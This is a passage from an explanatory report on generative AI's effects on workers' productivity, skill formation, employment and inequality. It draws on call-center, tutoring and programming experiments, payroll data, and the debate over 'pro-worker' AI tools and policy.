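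- whether workers will use the tool or lose tasks to it
- how much more their employer will produce
- whether new jobs will appear there or at other companies
- which later inventions will build on it

Inventors may not know either. Smith points out in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* that technologists failed to predict how the last round of AI would affect workers.

The effects also take time to appear and may differ between groups. When AT&T introduced mechanical telephone switches, many operators lost their jobs, and those who found new ones often earned less. Later groups of young women found other work without a large fall in wages, EIG reports. An official assessing the switch after a few years would have judged it differently from one assessing it later. Danish pay records showed no effect of AI on earnings two years after ChatGPT appeared, so they would have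 given officials no reason to subsidize one chatbot over another.

Governments can, however, measure wages and employment. If they make it cheaper to hire people, for example by lowering payroll taxes, they reduce the incentive to automate without judging each tool. Automation patents respond to low-skill wages, which suggests that inventors would respond to this too. But such a policy is less targeted than a fuel tax. It would reward employers for jobs that would have existed anyway, and it would reward jobs that need little expertise as much as jobs that make workers' skills more valuable.

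## An AI assistant that helped new call-center agents most

An employer that records each worker's output can partly tell within months whether an AI tool has helped workers, which a government may struggle to do. Call centers record almost everything, and *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; published in The Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025) used such records to measure the effect of giving an AI assistant to a software company's customer support agents. The assistant worked as an expertise-leveling tool, because the newest and weakest agents improved most and the best ones hardly at all.

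### Suggestions learned from the best agents

The company sells business software to small and medium-sized American firms. Its agents answer customers' technical questions by chat, such as why they cannot log in or how to deduct child support from an employee's pay. A chat takes about 40 minutes, and the agent spends much of that time working out what is wrong. Nearly nine in ten agents in the study worked outside the United States, mostly in the Philippines.

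A separate AI firm built the assistant on one of OpenAI's GPT language models. It trained the model further on past support conversations, labeled to show whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the company considered the agent a top performer. This let the model learn good agents' habits that nobody had written down. For example, good agents often ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong problem. The firm also trained the model to favor replies that showed empathy.

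During a chat, the assistant displayed suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents, which only the agent could see. The agent could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. The assistant made no suggestions when it had too little training data for the situation. Agents followed 38 percent of the suggestions on average.

After a pilot in August 2020, the company gave the assistant to more agents that fall and winter. Each agent first needed a three-hour online training session, and only two people from the AI firm ran these. The company had also paid for a limited number of licenses. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that enough people stayed to answer customers. Colleagues doing the same job therefore started using the assistant at different times.

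Brynjolfsson and colleagues had records of 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 received the assistant. Agents using it solved 2.5 problems an hour and agents who never had it solved 1.7, but part of that gap is not due to the assistant, because the agents who received it were already solving 2.0 before they had it. The researchers therefore compared each agent's improvement with the change among agents who did not yet have access, and allowed for experience. On this measure, the assistant added 0.30 problems an hour, or 15 percent.

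Managers decided when each agent started using the assistant, so they may have favored agents who were about to improve anyway. The pilot helps to rule this out, because the company chose pilot participants at random and the 22 whom the researchers could identify improved by a similar amount.

### Faster learning for new agents

The researchers ranked agents by skill, based on their speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction over the three months before they received the assistant.

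| Agents | Change in problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| All | +0.30 (15 percent) |
| Least skilled fifth | +0.5 (36 percent) |
| Most skilled fifth | No increase |
| Less than one month in the job | +0.7 |
| More than a year in the job | No increase |

New agents started out solving about 1.8 problems an hour. They reached 2.5 after two months with the assistant, compared with eight to ten months without it. Among agents with less than six months in the job, the assistant was also associated with a fall in the quitting rate from 25 percent to about 15 percent. This result is less certain than the others, because the company may have given licenses to people it expected to stay.

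The extra speed did not lower quality on average. Agents solved about 82 percent of customers' problems before they had the assistant and slightly more afterward, and customers were just as willing to recommend them. Customers also wrote more politely, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. But the most skilled agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems and received slightly lower ratings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the suggestions distracted these agents, or tempted them to send an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

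In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a randomized experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba with agents who handle complaints about online orders, often in several chats at once. An assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution, and the agents could change or ignore both. The weakest agents again gained most. With the assistant, the top fifth received lower ratings, and more of their customers came back with the same problem within three days. These agents spent longer away from each chat, so customers waited longer for replies.

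### Pay for the agents who supplied the methods

Several features of the American assistant probably helped spread the top performers' methods. The labels identified conversations worth imitating. The suggestions arrived when an agent needed them, whereas a manager could review only a few chats at a weekly meeting. Agents could also try a suggestion and see how the customer reacted. After agents received the assistant, the wording of weak and strong agents became more alike, mostly because the weak agents changed theirs.

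Some of the improvement was real learning. When the software occasionally failed, agents who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than before they had it, while those who had often ignored it did not. All the agents used essentially the same design, so the study cannot show which feature mattered most. Experiments that vary the interface are better suited to that question.

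The agents earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour. Managers said the bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of take-home pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, but the managers they interviewed thought the assistant may have raised bonuses. The managers also said that companies commonly raise the targets when too many agents meet them. For example, if an agent solves 2.0 problems an hour and needs 2.2 for a bonus, she would get it if the assistant raised her rate to 2.3. If the company then raised the target to 2.5, she would lose the bonus and be solving 15 percent more problems an hour for her old pay.

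The top agents supplied many of the conversations used to train the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe no payment for this beyond the usual wage and bonuses, and they ask whether companies should pay for it. The top agents followed more suggestions over time, so they may produce fewer original solutions for training later versions.

General Electric's record-playback lathes also let a company reuse the skill of its best workers. But a lathe needed a new recording for every new part, so the company still needed its machinists. A language model can suggest replies to questions that no top agent has answered in that exact form, so top agents have less bargaining power. The same conversations could also train a chatbot that answers customers directly, and the company could reverse its design decision to keep a person in the chat.

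The company got more work for each hour it paid for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate it could have handled the same number of problems in 12 percent fewer hours of work. It may also have saved on recruitment, since industry estimates put the cost of replacing an agent at $10,000 to $20,000. Whether it would cut jobs depends partly on how many more questions customers ask when help is faster, just as the electricians' jobs depended on the demand for wiring.

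### Two workers and an improving tool

Even if pay followed output exactly, the gains could go to different workers as the assistant improved. In *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025), a job consists of two tasks, and each worker has a level of skill in each. In the simplest version, with *s₁* and *s₂* for the two skills, a worker's output is:

*output = √(s₁ × s₂)*

An automated tool can do one of the tasks at a certain level, called its capability. A worker uses the tool only if its capability exceeds the worker's own skill at that task, and the capability then replaces that skill in the formula.

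Suppose the two tasks are diagnosing the problem and dealing with the customer. A strong agent has a skill of 4 in diagnosis and 9 with customers, which gives an output of √(4 × 9) = 6. A weak agent has skills of 1 and 4, which gives an output of √(1 × 4) = 2. The company then introduces a diagnostic tool and keeps improving it.

| Capability of the diagnostic tool | Strong agent's output | Weak agent's output | Gap |
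|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 2.25 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 25 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

Until the tool's capability reaches 4, only the weak agent uses it, and the gap narrows. Beyond 4, both agents use it, and they differ only in how well they deal with customers. Each improvement in diagnosis is then worth more to the agent who is better with customers, so the gap widens. An experiment run when the capability was 2.25 would show the tool narrowing the gap, while one that compared capabilities of 9 and 16 would show the gap widening as the tool improved.

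Benzell and Myers measure inequality mainly as the difference in output. In the example, the ratio of the strong agent's output to the weak agent's falls from 3 to 1.5 and stays there. With a lower elasticity of substitution between the two tasks, the ratio can rise too. At an elasticity of 0.5, it starts at about 3.5, falls to 1.4 when the capability reaches 4, and then climbs toward 2.25. Whether the tool eventually favors the strong agent therefore depends on the measure of inequality and on the job.

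The result also depends on whether the same people are good at both tasks. If they aren't, the engineer's choice of which task to automate can decide who gains. Suppose one agent has skills of 16 in diagnosis and 1 with customers, for an output of 4, and another has skills of 1 and 4, for an output of 2. A diagnostic tool with a capability of 4 brings the second agent level with the first, and a capability of 9 puts the second agent ahead, with 6 against 4. If the tool instead deals with customers and has a capability of 4, only the first agent uses it, which doubles that agent's output to 8 and widens the gap from 2 to 6.

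Across the whole population, people who are good at one mental skill tend to be good at others. Benzell and Myers find a correlation of 0.61 between American workers' scores on the math and verbal parts of the SAT, a college entrance test. This may help explain why seven of the ten experiments they list, including the call-center study, found that AI narrowed the gap in output. The other three, on investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating, found the opposite. But companies tend to hire people of similar overall ability, and within such a group someone who is weaker at one task is usually stronger at another, so the pattern inside a company can be the reverse of the one in the whole population.

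The call-center results fit the early part of the table, where the tool is better than the weak agents and worse than the strong ones. But the best agents followed more and more suggestions even though the quality of their work fell slightly, which does not fit the assumption that workers use a tool only when it is better than they are.

Benzell and Myers also consider tools for both tasks. Once the tools are good enough, every worker in the model produces the same amount, because no task is left that some do better than others. Employers then have little reason to pay any of them for their skill.

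### Lower skill requirements across the labor market

In the two-task model, workers stay in the same job, but a tool that makes a job easier also lets other people apply for it. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) estimates such effects across the American labor market. In its model, AI can automate a task, augment it so that everyone does it faster, or *simplify* it by lowering the skill it requires.

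Suppose a fully qualified worker earns $40 an hour in a job that requires a skill level of 8. Someone with a skill level of 4 would produce half as much and earn $20, so they stay in another job that pays $25. AI then lowers the required skill level to 5, and the same person could produce 80 percent as much and earn $32. Many people in this position switch jobs, and the extra supply lowers the price of the work by 10 percent. The newcomers end up with $28.80, more than the $25 they earned before, while the original workers' pay falls to $36. Althoff and Reichardt find that the occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative wages fall the most.

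Althoff and Reichardt estimated the model from the careers of Americans whom a government survey has followed since 1979. In the model, workers have five kinds of skill, build them up on the job, and can change occupation at a cost. The researchers had several language models rate how far AI could augment, automate or simplify each task, and checked the ratings against experts' assessments and the results of experiments. They then simulated slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

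In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28 percent, and the 90–10 ratio, which is the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th, falls by 24 percent. Simplification accounts for most of the fall in inequality. Augmentation and automation produce most of the rise in average wages but barely affect inequality, because they leave workers' relative strengths much as they were. Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and math skills keep much of theirs.

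These results assume that everyone uses AI, but less skilled workers have been slower to adopt it. When Althoff and Reichardt add a cost of adoption that is higher for these workers, the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15 percent, but the gain in average wages shrinks from 28 percent to 0.3 percent. An employer can lower this cost, as the software company did when it paid for licenses and training. Danish workers were also much more likely to use chatbots when their employers supplied them.

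The model also assumes that firms compete for workers and pay them exactly what they add to output, so no employer can keep the gain by raising a target. It includes one drawback that is hard to see in a short study. People build skills by doing demanding work, so easier tasks teach them less and average skill falls. Some call-center agents kept their speed when the software failed, which suggests that an assistant can also teach. But the study ended within months, too soon to show whether they would become as good as the agents who had learned without help.

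In the November 2025 version of the paper (Althoff and Reichardt, 2025), math was the only skill that became more valuable, and architects and engineers were among those whose wages fell. In the 2026 version, architecture and engineering degrees gained value. Simplification was the main equalizing force in both versions, which makes that conclusion firmer than the forecast for any one occupation.

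Other assumptions about AI lead to a worse outcome for call-center agents. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, classify customer service as work that AI can replace. If a program can do an hour of support work for $12, no employer will pay a person more than that, and the wage falls each time the program gets cheaper. Workers who help build AI gain more than the economy grows, while workers AI neither replaces nor needs, such as nurses, gain at the same rate as the economy. Total output rises enough to leave everyone better off, but only if a government redistributes the gains through taxes and transfers.

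In Jackson and Kanik's study, agents compete with the program, whereas in Althoff and Reichardt's, less skilled workers use it to enter better jobs. A company could use similar software either way, so it matters which use employers have chosen in practice.

### Young workers in the payroll data

American payroll records suggest that beginners have so far found it harder to get work in the occupations that AI affects most. It should have become easier if AI mainly lowered the skill that jobs require. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with.

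Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent.

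The gap comes from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving. The call-center study suggests how this could happen even with a tool that helps beginners. If 15 out of 100 new agents quit instead of 25, the company has ten fewer vacancies to fill, and if each agent handles more chats, it may leave some of the remaining vacancies open. Beginners who already have jobs benefit, but the people the company would otherwise have hired don't get an offer.

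Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared ways of using AI. They used an index from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, which sorts samples of Claude conversations into automating use, where the person hands a task over to the model, and complementary use, where the person works on it with the model's help. They then matched the conversations to occupations. Where the share of automating use was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between occupations, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew by about 10 percentage points less. More complementary use had no clear relation to young workers' employment, but it was associated with about 2.4 points more employment growth for workers in their forties.

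This seems to support the advice to build tools that assist people, but both sides of the comparison involve the same product, Claude, so they differ in the tasks and in how people used the model, not in design. The complementary uses were also associated with gains for experienced workers, not for the beginners whom the call-center assistant helped most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, and complements knowledge that comes only with practice.

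### Objections to the payroll evidence

Critics objected as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues now answer several objections and concede parts of others. Their estimate is almost unchanged when they account for rising interest rates, which could have hurt the same occupations, and the gap kept growing after rates had peaked. The pattern also remains when they exclude technology firms.

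Adjusting for education makes more difference. Without any adjustment, employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the gap to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. If the pandemic or something else hurt young graduates in general, 9 points is the better estimate. If AI hurts them because it replaces what colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

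Timing is also a problem, because the most exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and began to lose ground before ChatGPT existed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the relative position of these occupations has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020. Roughly 13 of those points undid the earlier boom. The other 17 came later, and a simple return to normal cannot explain them. Lambert and Schindler attribute much of the pattern to remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this in the ADP data, and think the difference may come from the data each team used.

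The most serious doubt is whether ADP's customers represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP data but about 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and disagree mainly for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. Even so, the 19 percent figure describes the firms in the sample more reliably than it describes all young Americans, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused it.

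### Call-center jobs and pay since the study

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that young workers' employment had declined in exposed occupations, including customer support. Official figures show losses for the occupation as a whole. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the government considers exposed to AI fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. Customer service representatives had the largest losses. The group also includes medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing fast, so the other occupations did worse than the 0.2 percent decline suggests.

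The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the decline to continue, according to its *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34*. The trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2025) puts the projected fall at 5 percent over the decade, from about 2.8 million jobs. Phone menus and self-service websites were already reducing the number of these jobs before language models, so AI is probably responsible for only part of the decline. Some employers do name AI as the reason. In September 2025, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce said it had cut 4,000 customer service jobs because it needed fewer people.

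Most of the agents in the call-center study worked in the Philippines. Fortune reported in August 2026, using figures from the Philippine industry's trade association, that call-center employment there had risen every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million. This growth began long before AI assistants, and companies may just have kept moving work to countries with lower wages. But an assistant could speed up the move. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that the assistant they studied made agents' written English sound more like that of native speakers, and that the improvement was larger in the Philippines than in the United States. A tool that helps new agents catch up with experienced ones may also help Philippine agents catch up with American ones, which would benefit the Philippine agents but might lead some American agents to lose their jobs.

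Pay is harder to track. In the ADP data, base pay for young workers has grown at about the same rate in exposed occupations as in others. But base pay excludes bonuses, and any reward the call-center agents got for solving more problems would have come through their bonuses. They would have lost that reward if their employer had raised the targets.

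## AI tools designed to build skill, and the pro-worker AI proposal

The call-center agents all had much the same assistant, so their records can't show which designs help people learn. Other researchers have given people different versions of an AI tool, taken it away, and tested what they could do without it.

### Hints instead of answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports such an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school math students in Turkey. The researchers built two tutors on OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would solve a problem for any student who asked. GPT Tutor had extra instructions, written with input from teachers, to guide students with hints. One group used each tutor, and a third had only their notes and textbook. In each session, students first solved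 practice problems with the help available to their group, then took an exam with no help.

| Group | Practice score (no AI = 100) | Exam score (no AI = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | About 100 |

Students with GPT Base often asked for the solution and copied it. According to the 2024 draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, they did not notice that they were learning less. Students with GPT Tutor more often tried an answer themselves or asked for help.

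Both tutors used the same model, so a set of instructions was enough to remove most of the harm. Students with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high in practice as students with a textbook, but they learned no more. A school that looked only at practice scores would have rated both tutors far above the textbook. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both the hints and the teachers' input, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

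Other designs have improved people's skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practiced empathic conversation while an AI evaluated and coached them. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures, enough to move an average person ahead of roughly 84 percent of the group. But making learners do more of the thinking does not always help. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those who got direct advice on what to change had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who got only prompts to reflect.

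Fan distinguishes a tool's design from how a person divides the thinking with it. One student can click through hints without reading them, and another can ask ordinary ChatGPT to explain a method. A designer controls only the tool's design. No trial in Fan's review has randomly assigned how people divide the thinking, so the evidence on that is weaker. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), about six in ten participants with AI used it to get answers directly. They later solved 65 percent of problems on their own, against 76 percent for those who had asked for hints. People who want answers may be less motivated to begin with, but the participants who got answers directly also did worse than on their own earlier test, so motivation is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

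Designers can influence how people use a tool by changing how easy it is to get help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which some people could get AI help at a lower cost than others. Those with the lower cost asked for help more often, and people who asked for help did worse once the AI was no longer available.

### Programmers who learn on the job

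Most workers learn new skills while trying to finish a task. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) recreated this situation with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks as fast as they could. Half were allowed to use a chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

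The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that this group averaged 50 percent on the quiz, while the group without AI averaged 67 percent. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

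Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how they had worked:

| How the programmer used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
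| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the exact scores mean little. But people using the same assistant ended up knowing very different amounts, and some of the approaches people learned the most from took only a few minutes longer than having the assistant do everything.

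Shen and Tamkin expected agents, which edit the code themselves, to harm skills more than a chat assistant would, because users would not have to think about what to ask. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea by having 54 computer science students build a web game based on tic-tac-toe. Some got an agent that changed their code directly. The others got a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write the program themselves. Both tools ran on the same model. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code without looking at it, and added features to the game with only the chatbot to help.

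People who used the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately but understood their code much less, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a large gap. They did not do much better at adding features, although they had started from better programs. Beginners with the agent wrote code as accurate as that of more knowledgeable students but understood it less well, so an employer who saw only the finished programs could not have told the two groups apart.

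Students with the agent said they understood their code less well, but they still preferred using the agent because it was quick and easy. A company that sells a tool designed to teach may therefore lose customers to a company whose tool just does the work. Students may never need the understanding they lost if they always have an agent, but the loss matters if the agent fails or someone has to check its code.

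These experiments lasted a few hours at most. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed signs of relying on AI improved more slowly, except for those who also appeared on the rosters of elite contests. The elite programmers may have used AI to support their practice while the others used it to avoid practicing. But people who are already improving quickly are also more likely to reach an elite contest, and observational data can't show which came first.

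### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

The most developed case for building such tools on a large scale comes from Acemoglu and colleagues. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. To explain the idea, they invent three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, an occupation with 161,000 workers in the United States and median pay of $79,000 in 2024:

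- The Aviation Maintenance Automator watches through cameras and sensors on a hard hat, and tells an untrained person what to do next.
- The AMT Assistant helps a trained mechanic, who uploads readings, photographs and notes. It suggests tests and repairs, fills in the paperwork and creates practice cases.
- AMT Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft and supports them when they start doing so.

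Acemoglu and colleagues think the Automator would lower mechanics' pay even if airlines hired more of them, since airlines would no longer have to pay for years of training. The Assistant is much closer to what they want, because it makes skilled mechanics better at hard repairs. But it also lets junior mechanics do work that once needed senior ones, so some experienced mechanics could be worse off. Liftoff is the only tool they endorse without reservation, because there are almost no existing spacecraft mechanics for newcomers to undercut. They concede that this makes it unusual, and that today's trainees may resent the next version of the tool when it trains their competitors.

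The Automator and the Assistant could run on much the same software, since both assess an aircraft and recommend the next step. A designer can make the Assistant hard for an untrained person to use, for instance by having it offer several diagnoses and leaving the choice to the mechanic. But federal rules currently protect mechanics more than such design choices do. Anyone without a certificate has to work under a certified mechanic, whatever the software can do. If the government dropped this rule, an airline could give the Assistant to lower-paid staff and test how well they did the work.

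### Tools already in use

Acemoglu and colleagues also give five examples outside the hypothetical hangar. One is Schneider Electric's AI assistant for its engineers and electricians. Engineers with graduate degrees used to read sensor data and requests for help from customers' factories, write maintenance reports and translate them. The assistant now drafts the reports and the engineers correct them, which reportedly halves the average time per report.

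Acemoglu and colleagues expect this to raise demand for engineers and electricians, but they have no wage data. Their only figure is for labor saved. If an engineer spends 20 hours a week on reports, the assistant frees ten. The engineer might use them for harder repairs that nobody had time for, or the company might employ fewer engineers. As with the electricians' faster wiring, the result depends on how much more maintenance customers buy when it gets cheaper.

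They are similarly cautious about a US Patent and Trademark Office tool that finds earlier inventions resembling a new application. By June 2024, almost 80 percent of examiners had used it or another of the office's AI search features. They count it as helping workers if examiners use the time saved for deeper comparisons, but it may merely save labor if examiners do the same work faster. The teaching tool they are helping to develop, which would suggest how to group students by their difficulties, does not exist yet.

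The clearest evidence comes from China. Food couriers there have to phone customers to get into locked buildings, so couriers with hearing impairments completed fewer orders and got more bad reviews than others with similar experience. In 2024 one delivery platform added a program to its app that turns the courier's text into speech and the customer's speech into text. The gap in reviews closed, and hearing-impaired couriers began to outperform the others. They had typically worked longer hours and stayed longer on the platform, but because of the phone calls, that experience had not shown in their results. This is the only one of the five examples with measured results for the workers themselves, and those results cover performance, not pay.

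The last example is Empowerment Companion, the assistant for cleaners, which a start-up developed with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the difference between it and Amazon's Flex app to "intention rather than technology".

Empowerment Companion uses a camera to check whether the cleaner has finished the job, and sends the cleaner back if not. In Colombia, the call-center company Teleperformance has used AI to watch employees at home through cameras, log them as idle when they stop typing, and send managers a screenshot if they eat at their desks. A cleaning company that bought Empowerment Companion could use its camera in a similar way with few changes to the program. If the difference between the two tools lies in the intention behind them, workers lose their protection when the tool gets a new owner.

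### Why companies may build too few of them

If such tools make workers more productive, companies should want them, but Acemoglu and colleagues think companies buy too few. They describe this as an informal assessment and say no authoritative estimates exist. They consider two explanations that involve no market failure. The tools may be less profitable than automation, or companies may expect AI to replace workers so soon that buying tools to help them would waste money. They doubt that these fully explain the shortfall, and offer several other explanations.

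Rents make it worthwhile for employers to replace well-paid workers. Managers in a conflict with a union may also want to depend less on its members, and a tool that makes skilled workers more essential would strengthen the union.

AI developers may also have reasons to favor automation. The leading companies already know how to build and sell automation software, while tools for workers might take years of investment or compete with their main products. Start-ups often build on the large companies' models and hope to be bought by them, so they follow the same direction. Workers may also not want to learn a new way of working. Finally, Acemoglu and colleagues believe that the field is dominated by an ideology whose highest goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities.

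These explanations differ in strength. Economists widely accept that market power and rents can distort what companies build, and the evidence on car patents shows that path dependence occurs. It is harder to call a shared belief among engineers a market failure, because an investor who disagreed could profit by funding what the others neglect.

The nine policies they propose address a variety of problems:

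| Policy | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Use public spending on health care and education to ask for such tools | Few buyers ask for them |
| Hire AI experts into government | Officials cannot judge the tools |
| Direct research grants to them | Little research on tools that support good decisions and learning |
| Fund them through prize competitions | Public money can protect weak projects |
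| Tax hiring and machines equally | The US tax code favors machines and software |
| Enforce competition law | A few large companies set the direction for the rest |
| Give workers a voice in how employers use AI | Workers have little influence |
| Protect workers' expertise in law | Companies train AI on employees' work without paying for it |
| Loosen occupational licensing | Nurses may not do tasks that AI would let them do |

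The first policy has the most money behind it. US government insurance programs paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion the country spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers 92 percent of spending on schools. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that financial incentives and penalties raised the share of American hospitals with electronic records from about 10 percent to nearly all in less than a decade. This shows that the government can get hospitals to install software, but not that officials can pick the software that makes nurses' skills more valuable.

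Acemoglu has since proposed a shorter list of policies. In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (2026), a July essay, he calls for equal tax rates on labor and capital, subsidies for demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising, and a market in which experts can sell high-quality data. He wants the advertising tax to weaken a business model he blames for the present direction of AI. But he thinks a change of perspective matters more than any single policy, according to IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026). At a Hamilton Project event, he likewise said that efforts to steer AI would fail if everyone left them to the government, and that researchers in the industry had to change their priorities (*Event recap—AI + work*, 2026).

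### Can expertise spread and stay valuable?

Gans finds the definition of pro-worker technology paradoxical. Such technology is supposed to expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable largely because few people have it, so a tool that gives it to more people tends to lower its price. By this logic, he argues, universal schooling would count as a mixed blessing, because literate people lost their advantage once everyone could read.

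Suppose 10 experts earn $60 an hour and 90 other workers earn $20, for a total of $2,400. A tool then enables 30 of the others to do expert work. If expert pay falls to $45, the 40 people now doing that work earn $1,800 and the remaining 60 earn $1,200, for a total of $3,000. The original experts lose a quarter of their pay, but workers as a group gain. If expert pay falls to $25, the total is only $2,200, and workers as a group earn less even though 30 of them got a raise. In this example, the group loses whenever expert pay falls below $30.

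Gans compares the experts to a monopoly, which can earn more profit than a whole competitive industry. Such a tool might lower total pay, but he does not think this makes it undesirable, any more than the same possibility makes schooling undesirable. In the example, all buyers of expert work also pay less for it.

Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this in their essay. They say that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" don't always mean the same thing, so a tool can be well worth having and still hurt some workers. New tasks also avoid the paradox, at least for a while, because people can learn them without taking work from anyone. But most of the essay's real examples combine new tasks with help for less experienced workers, so it is rarely clear whether a tool meets their definition. Their ninth policy, on licensing, would encourage the type of tool they decline to call unambiguously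 good for workers.

Autor, one of the three, was more hopeful about this type of tool two years earlier. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), he presented the spread of expertise to more workers as the great opportunity in AI.

AEI takes up Gans's argument and adds that people often guess wrong about which inventions will destroy jobs. Many expected cash machines to eliminate bank tellers, but the machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and tellers moved into customer service. A government that had discouraged cash machines to protect tellers would have prevented these changes.

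Gans also calls the policies a "laundry list" with no obvious connection to a bias in the market. That criticism is fair for AI expertise in government and prize competitions, which are sensible whatever is wrong with the market. It is less fair for taxing hiring and software equally, which, like lower payroll taxes, would reduce the incentive to automate without requiring officials to judge each tool. It is also less fair for paying employees whose work trains the company's AI, which the call center did not do.

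### Whose tasks the machine takes over

Before the proposal appeared, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) made a broader argument in *The Turing Transformation* that AI's effect on inequality depends more on whose tasks a machine automates than on whether it automates them. They start from a model that Acemoglu had used to warn about AI, in which a job has two tasks that must both be done. One requires a rare skill, and almost anyone can do the other. A company normally hires skilled people to do both, because dividing a job between two people wastes time on coordination.

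An AI then takes over the skilled task. In Acemoglu's version, every available worker already has the skill, so nobody new can enter the trade, and wages may fall if the AI is expensive or dividing the job is wasteful. Agrawal and colleagues assume instead that many people lack the skill and earn little elsewhere. The AI lets them do the job too, so skilled workers lose their premium, many others earn more, and total pay can rise without any new tasks. The results are opposite mainly because the two versions differ in how many people were kept out of the job by lacking one skill.

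The version published by Brookings gives several examples besides ride-hailing. An AI that diagnoses illness could hurt some of America's 760,000 doctors and help its 3 million registered nurses. On eBay, machine translation raised sellers' exports by 17.5 percent, which benefited sellers who spoke only one language.

Technologies that gave people new abilities have sometimes widened inequality. Computers and the internet did things no human could do, and mostly raised the pay of educated workers while reducing demand for clerks and bookkeepers. Agrawal and colleagues therefore advise engineers to look for skills that earn unusually high incomes and build machines that let many more people benefit from those skills.

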